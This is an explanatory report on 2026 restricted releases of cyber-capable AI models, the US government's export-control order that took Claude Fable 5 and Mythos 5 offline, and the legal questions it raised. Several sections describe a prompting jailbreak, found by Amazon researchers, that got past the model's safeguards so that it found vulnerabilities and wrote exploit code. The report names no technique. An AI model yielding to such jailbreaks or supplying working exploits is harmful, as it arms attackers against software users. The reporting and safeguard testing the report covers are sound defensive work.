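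Google announced Argon without a date for a general launch and planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the decision as withholding the model from the public, which was accurate until Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). OpenAI had waited 12 days for the government's green light on GPT-5.6, so the length of a preview is a poor guide to whether a government asked for it.

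Partners kept their special access when Google released Argon to the public. Google expanded Fairwind to hundreds more organisations at the same time, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Partners lost their head start, but they could still find a version with fewer restrictions useful.

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs, and to try them first on a less capable Opus model. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

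This is less of a reversal than it seems. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders can make the same request. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise, and they blocked many harmless requests about security. The public got a model of the same class with much of its cyber ability blocked, and defenders who needed that ability still had to be on an access list.

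In October Anthropic made this selective access permanent through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier called Specialized Access. Security teams, including those outside Glasswing, can apply for the tier that suits their work, and those accepted get Anthropic's most capable models with classifiers that block less. The program is closer to a standing system of vetted users than to a preview.

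### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful activity, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the aim is to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

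No government requested this hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as a first attempt to follow rules that he wants Congress to pass. He also hopes that other companies will copy them. He thinks responsible practices help a company recruit, which pushes its competitors to adopt them too.

Amodei announced a separate delay to training in the same essay. This delay means the next model will be built later than planned, whereas the release pause can keep a finished model from the public. Anthropic postponed the next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails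 in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. An ordinary preview limits only outsiders' access and leaves the developer's own use of the model unchanged.

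A voluntary pause can set a company back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a release pause with no end date could set Anthropic back further. But Anthropic decides when its systems are good enough and can end the pause without anyone else's approval. The pause is therefore a weaker assurance than a hold that somebody else has to lift, particularly since the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and now has more investors to answer to.

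The pause also makes the October programme more important. Anthropic promised the vetted security teams in the programme access to "new models moving forward". If it keeps that promise during the pause, those teams could get its next model while the public waits indefinitely.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main argument for a preview is that it gives defenders time. The software developer Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), he gives the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model this good at security research. Flynn makes the same case for Fairwind.

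The early results support this. Before the April announcement, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three in detail:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
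- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine

The maintainers had patched all three flaws by the time Anthropic wrote about them. By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each.

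When Anthropic announced the expansion, it did not say how many of the flaws had been fixed. It wrote that the bottleneck in cybersecurity had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models like Mythos find. The figure of 10,000 is therefore good evidence that the model finds flaws quickly, but much weaker evidence that software has become safer. Attackers can still find unpatched flaws, and a long queue of reports can overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

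The money Anthropic committed in April only partly addresses this problem. It offered up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Many partners use the model to write patches, so the credits also pay for some repairs. But a maintainer still has to check and release each patch, and users then have to install it.

How much time defenders have depends on how soon other companies catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. By the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploitation. This suggests that defenders should not plan on having the full year, though one company's result on one benchmark does not refute a forecast about many companies.

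Google says that during the preview, Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it, Zorz reports, so it is unclear whether patients' data is any safer.

A second argument is that problems with the model itself appear while few people are using it. Google's adjustments to Argon's guardrails are an example. This works only if some testers use the version the public will get, because a defender with an unguarded model cannot test whether the guardrails work.

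### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its Glasswing preview then had about 200 members, or at most about one for every thousand that would need the tools.

Many of those outside the preview still benefit. When a partner repairs the Linux kernel, everyone who installs the update is safer, including small firms with no connection to Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with organisations whose code many others use. The preview helps much less with software that a firm wrote for itself, since no partner is likely to examine it. Such a firm can use tools built on public models, such as Claude Security or Google's CodeMender, but those models are weaker than the one the partners use.

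Foreign organisations had much better access when Anthropic chose the partners than when the US government did. Anthropic chose them by how many people an attack could harm, and its June expansion covered more than 15 countries. The government's approval on 26 June covered only American organisations. A European electricity supplier could easily meet Anthropic's criterion but would be excluded from the government's approval, however important it was. If it runs the same software as an American supplier, excluding it leaves a weakness that could spread across borders.

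Secrecy makes these choices hard to challenge. Keeping partners' names private is partly justified, because attackers could use a list to work out whose accounts are worth stealing, although Anthropic named 11 of the most obvious targets and Google displays the logos of some Fairwind partners. There is much less reason to keep the selection criteria secret. Without them, a rejected organisation cannot tell whether it failed a security check, was too small or was not a valued customer. Being a partner may also be commercially valuable.

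Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might be the best place for this work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria and would have no products to sell to applicants. Anthropic and Google still run their own programmes.

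## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The Commerce Department's order reached the company on Friday 12 June, and by about 10 pm that day customers had lost access to both models. The department withdrew the order's controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the hours before the order, including what the government asked for and whether the company refused.

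### Testing and tension before the launch

Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), outside testers in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute did not find one either, but made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic warned on launch day that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

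The US government had also helped to test the safeguards, but it is less clear whether it approved the launch. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic did not legally need approval, since the June executive order was voluntary. An official may have said something encouraging without meaning it as formal clearance. But if the government was told the date several times and did not object, the launch can hardly have surprised it.

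Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it was challenging the resulting "supply chain risk" label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on Washington Post reporting, describes a second dispute over the foreign partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

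The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, over this kind of access. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off a global telecommunications company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted to use export controls against Anthropic before anyone reported a jailbreak.

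### Amazon's report

The report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company since 2023. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch and found a way to bypass the safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities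 of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

This version, from people familiar with Amazon, makes the company's role sound almost accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) attributes another version to a Politico source, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often seek its advice on security risks. That fits the second version slightly better, but Amazon might also have said it to avoid looking like an informer. Either way, Amazon had a lot of money at stake in Anthropic, so the warning is hard to explain as an attempt to damage Anthropic.

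In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, played down Amazon's influence. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum within about a day of Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so they had little time to examine the new finding. Any thorough evaluation must have relied heavily on what they already knew about Mythos.

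### Friday 12 June

An official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that in a call at 1 pm Eastern Time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

The deadline passed at about 2:30 pm with the models still running. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic executives kept talking to the administration. They argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

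Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the deadline. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter invoked export-control law and named a general risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details, because Lutnick said who might misuse the models but did not explain how the jailbreak would help them.

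The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Glasswing partners could use that model's cyber capabilities without a jailbreak. The danger with Mythos 5 was that the wrong organisation might get an account. The earlier dispute over the telecommunications company was about this danger, and probably explains better than Amazon's report why the order included the model.

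Officials may also have acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. If officials had this concern but did not raise it, Anthropic was responding to only some of their reasons in Friday afternoon's discussions.

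### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States by location, but the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. The export rules treat American citizens and lawful permanent residents differently from everyone else. A French citizen with a green card could keep using Fable 5 in Chicago, but a French colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa could not, even if they shared a company account.

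An internet address or payment card does not show this difference. To obey the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have needed a way to immediately check the citizenship or residence status of every user, including the people using its business customers' accounts, and it had none. Mistakes could have brought criminal penalties, so turning the models off was much safer.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the order could also bar some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The government removed that obstacle for Mythos 5 on 26 June, when Lutnick reopened the model to approved American organisations by letter and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

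Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5, including Americans, and knew that the order would do so. Friday's events support the first claim, since officials had demanded before the letter that Anthropic take the models down, with no exception for American users. A jailbreak would also be as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad. It is harder to prove that officials had worked out the order's effect in advance, but they had spent hours asking for a complete shutdown and must have welcomed one.

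### What officials asked and how Anthropic responded

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, posted the best-known account of the administration's side on X on 13 June, and unnamed officials added to it. Anthropic explained its position in a statement on 12 June, and people close to the company gave reporters more details.

| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
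|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order | The government explicitly approved it |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It gave users a working cyberweapon | It exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find |
| What did officials ask for? | Anthropic should fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down |
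| How did Anthropic respond? | Amodei refused | The company disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve the issue |

The two accounts of the request differ less than they seem to. In both, a demand to withdraw the model came before the letter, and Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Nobody disputes that the company left the models running past the deadline, so it did refuse to withdraw them voluntarily, at least that afternoon.

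It is less certain that Anthropic refused to fix the fault. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real, so its position may have changed later in the day. A proper fix was also impossible within 90 minutes, since the classifier that eventually blocked the technique was not ready until late June. Anthropic could have taken a cruder step, such as sending all coding requests to Opus 4.8, but that would have removed much of the reason for using Fable 5. The ultimatum to "fix it or withdraw it" therefore left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw it.

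Anthropic had slightly longer than 90 minutes to think about the problem, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. The company complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, but this complaint was about what officials had provided. Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It knew about the technique, though it may not have known exactly what worried the government.

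According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Moussouris's judgement carries more weight on this point because she had read the report. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, which also makes Sacks's description look exaggerated.

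The administration's stronger argument was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it. Officials had just heard a warning from a major investor in Anthropic, and they may have thought a short pause was justified to give them time to check it. For Anthropic, a pause would have cut off its customers and set a precedent for doing so whenever somebody found a narrow jailbreak. The company argued in its statement that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost all new launches.

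Politics may also have influenced the decision. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. An official's complaint to Axios, "They screwed us", suggests that personal resentment also played a part. This makes it harder to know whether another company would have received the same letter, though it doesn't prove that the security concern was insincere.

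### Whether the government tried a hold first

An official told Axios that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models", according to Transformer. On its own, the phrase could describe a request to postpone the launch, which would mean the government tried a hold first and turned to a recall only when Anthropic refused.

The fuller accounts instead point to a voluntary recall. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic early on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release. Sacks also described a request to fix or withdraw a model that was already in use. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to pull Fable off the market voluntarily.

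None of these accounts includes a request to delay the launch. The earlier threat of export controls concerned a Mythos partner, and the NSA's reported campaign for controls took place inside the government. If Anthropic did tell officials the launch date several times, those officials could have asked for a delay. On the available evidence, the government asked for a voluntary recall before ordering one, but did not try to hold the model before launch.

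An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. This is the usual argument for a hold or a limited preview. Officials could have made it before 9 June, and restricting the model then would not have taken a working tool away from anyone.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. According to Herrera and Nolan, those talks had ended by Tuesday without an agreement.

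One obstacle was disagreement over what would count as a fix. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many security experts agreed with Anthropic that this was impossible. Anthropic could block the technique in Amazon's report, but it could not promise that nobody would find another.

Politico reported that by Thursday 18 June the two sides were working on a different kind of deal, which would restore access and set up a joint way to judge when a future jailbreak was dangerous enough to require action. An Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the models would be back "in the coming days", but the controls on Fable 5 remained for almost two more weeks.

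Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected American organisations. In his letter, he referred to "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

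### The terms of return

The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the few answers that still get past it may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's safeguards were already cautious at launch, when they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both real threats and false alarms. Anthropic did not publish a new figure with the redeployment, so outsiders cannot tell how much more common false alarms have become. Programmers whose requests are flagged still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

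Anthropic accepted this drawback to block a technique that it did not consider dangerous. It maintained that the technique was only a minor jailbreak, the mildest of its three grades. Consistent with that view, it later gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic could relax this rule at less risk.

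CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards, which were in place when Lutnick sent his letter, and the new ones. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the judgment of the government's own testers makes it harder to argue that the original safeguards were too weak for a public launch, though even strong safeguards can have a gap worth closing.

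Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded access before release. They will be able to test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share new safeguards for testing. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
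- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and securing frontier models.

Lutnick's list was shorter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he said in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Both lists include cooperation on future releases and sharing information about misuse. Only Anthropic's list includes the research teams and the computing power, so they may have been an offer from the company rather than a condition.

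Only the classifier fixed the fault that Amazon had reported. Most of the other terms did not depend on Amazon's findings, because they concern later models, future jailbreaks or the government's own research. Some extended existing arrangements, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years and had already shown it Fable 5. Anthropic newly promised wider access and faster reporting while the government was still deciding whether to let the company sell its best model.

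Anthropic's promises are also less voluntary than its announcement suggests. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic therefore risked losing Fable 5 again if it broke them, on top of the embarrassment that comes with breaking an ordinary voluntary commitment. The threat may have extended to future models, since the commitments covered their release.

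The government settled for a narrow repair and a broad promise of cooperation rather than a model that nobody could jailbreak, which suggests that the dispute was partly about whether officials could trust Anthropic to take them seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had made a similar point to Axios on 15 June, saying that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

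Anthropic wanted clearer rules for the next case, so it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. The companies were still drafting the scale when Fable 5 came back, and Lutnick had not committed to using it.

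## Who has the legal power to stop a model

The Commerce Department used export-control law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Congress wrote that law to regulate which goods and technical knowledge reach foreigners, and it gives officials no general power to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell to Americans. Whether the law covers a hosted model depends largely on whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export. Most lawyers who have written about the order doubt that it does. One of Anthropic's customers took the question to court but dropped the case after the models came back online.

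### How export control works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it authorises the president to control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover physical goods, software and "technology", which in export law means information, such as how to make a machine part.

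Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number, so a company can usually look up its product to see which destinations require a licence. If the company applies, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application along with Commerce.

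An export can also happen inside the United States, as a deemed export to a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* rule applies this principle to technology and source code (the text of a program as people write it) but expressly excludes object code (the version a computer runs).

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the public list. It sends the company an is-informed letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule. The June letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national and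 because the models had not previously been under any export restriction.

A company that receives an is-informed letter can still apply for a licence, so the letter is not formally a ban. But under one of the rules Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic therefore had little reason to expect that an ordinary application would bring its models back.

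### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's first legal basis was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA. It requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore had is-informed letters in mind when it wrote this provision. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the power before.

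But the secretary can use it only for technology the government has identified under subsection (a) of the same section. Several departments must identify the technology together, and they must consider what other countries are developing, how controls might affect development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The department could not have done all this for Fable 5 in the three days between its launch and the letter, so it would have to show that the government had already identified a wider category that included the model.

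The government might point to its earlier statements about AI. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that Commerce has repeatedly signalled over the past five years that it considers advanced AI within the scope of export controls. But those signals do not complete the process set out in the statute.

Four House members from both parties raised this problem on 18 June in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency and public notice process, but mistakenly cited 4817(b)(2)(B) instead of the notice requirement in (a)(2)(C). The paragraph they cited creates a separate difficulty for the government. When deciding how strict a control should be, the secretary must consider which countries are under restrictions and who will use the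 technology for what, but a licence requirement for all foreigners everywhere treats allies and adversaries the same.

The second legal basis, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, applies even if nobody has identified the technology in advance. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item the regulations cover. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" from a listed country or serve a "military-intelligence end use" there. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea.

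A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation belonging to a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use covers only work on military items from particular American control lists, such as developing, operating or repairing them. If GRU officers used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's network, the government would probably find it easier to rely on the end-user definition than the end-use one.

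Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed legal analysis of the letter, accepts that the finding of risk has some basis, since the models reportedly had offensive cyber capabilities that foreign military intelligence services would want. But the law firm objects to the letter's scope because it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

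The government can reasonably defend a worldwide rule. When BIS restricts chip sales, it can name the suspicious buyer, but it cannot do that for a service anyone can join online, because an intelligence officer could open an account from Singapore under a false name. However, a worldwide rule also catches many people who pose no such risk. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. It is hard to see a British government testing body as an unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence. The phrase "specific exports" also suggests a narrower rule than one covering all exports.

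### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Suppose a programmer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check some code. The request goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back a written answer. The weights never leave the server. The order is valid only if this exchange exports something that the regulations control.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered whether the controlled item could be the weights, the model's output, or access to the running model. He thought the weights fit best, since they are "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration had also tried to control the weights of advanced models, through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it.

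A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly, but not ordinary users, who never receive them. Even for those employees the law is not completely clear, because weights arguably resemble object code, which people cannot read and which the deemed-export rule excludes.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before today's AI models existed.

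The claim that access itself is an export conflicts with how BIS has treated cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting foreign customers use it remotely, provided that it does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) also reported in January that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

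The legal meaning of "release" is another problem for the government. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Release* rule, a foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to that person. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The programmer in Paris sees an answer about some code but learns nothing about Fable 5's weights or architecture.

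A supporter of the order could reply that users can learn about the model indirectly, through distillation. This means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which gives it some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. If enough answers amount to a partial copy, the company has arguably transferred some of its technology.

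The essay's response is based on object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it through slow, difficult work. So access does not normally count as a release just because somebody could extract the technology with a lot of effort. This seems right for ordinary users. Distillation also takes an enormous number of requests, which is a reason to limit suspicious bulk use but a weak reason to treat every question as an export.

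The government's better argument is about the model's output. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably includes AI output that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The "release" requirement would then be much easier to meet, because the definition of release covers written exchanges of technology with a foreign person, and a model's reply looks like one. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the company would struggle to argue that nothing had reached the user.

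Most of what Fable 5 writes is nothing like this, so the argument justifies a blanket order only if Anthropic cannot reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution on those grounds. The legal question then depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. Under this theory, the government has a stronger case against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than against Fable 5.

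The letter's wording does not help the government use this argument. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular outputs or identifying the controlled items those outputs would help someone develop or use. Mayer Brown still thinks BIS may have been trying to address the models' offensive outputs rather than claim authority over AI models in general. That narrower reading would worry other AI companies less.

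The main expert support for the order is Rozenshtein's description of the legal framework as "facially plausible". He published it on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he was inferring which powers Commerce had probably used. He was right about export control, but Lutnick did not set out the most promising version of his argument. Lawyers' assessments were more sceptical once they could read the letter.

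Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exclude published software. The essay calls this defence plausible, but it seems weak for Fable 5, since Anthropic sold access to the model without giving anyone a copy, and for Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better. Export law may therefore be least useful against open-weight models, which are also the hardest to recall.

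Some of the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover cloud-based services, so sanctions law might offer another way to stop a model. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which bars the government from controlling "informational materials". The essay treats this limit as a disadvantage of sanctions compared with export control. However, section 4817(b)(4) forbids the commerce secretary from using his emerging-technology power on technology described in the same part of IEEPA. If a court decided that Fable 5's answers were informational materials, Lutnick could lose his first legal basis too and have only the military-intelligence rule left.

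### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under ECRA, and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it. Representative Mike Lawler brought the bill to the floor on 12 January 2026 under a fast-track procedure, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the vote was 369 to 22.

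The House bill is mainly meant to close a gap in American chip controls. The current rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI processors, but those companies can rent the same processors from data centres in places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Because the processors never enter China, there is often no export to control.

Critics of the Fable 5 order cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have the power, since the House would otherwise have had no reason to vote to create it. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both make this argument. Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which announces one of the Senate versions, gives it some support by describing ECRA as not explicitly addressing remote access. But the power could still be implied, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove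 doubt. A bill that has passed only one chamber is also weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. BIS's advisory opinions are better evidence against the order.

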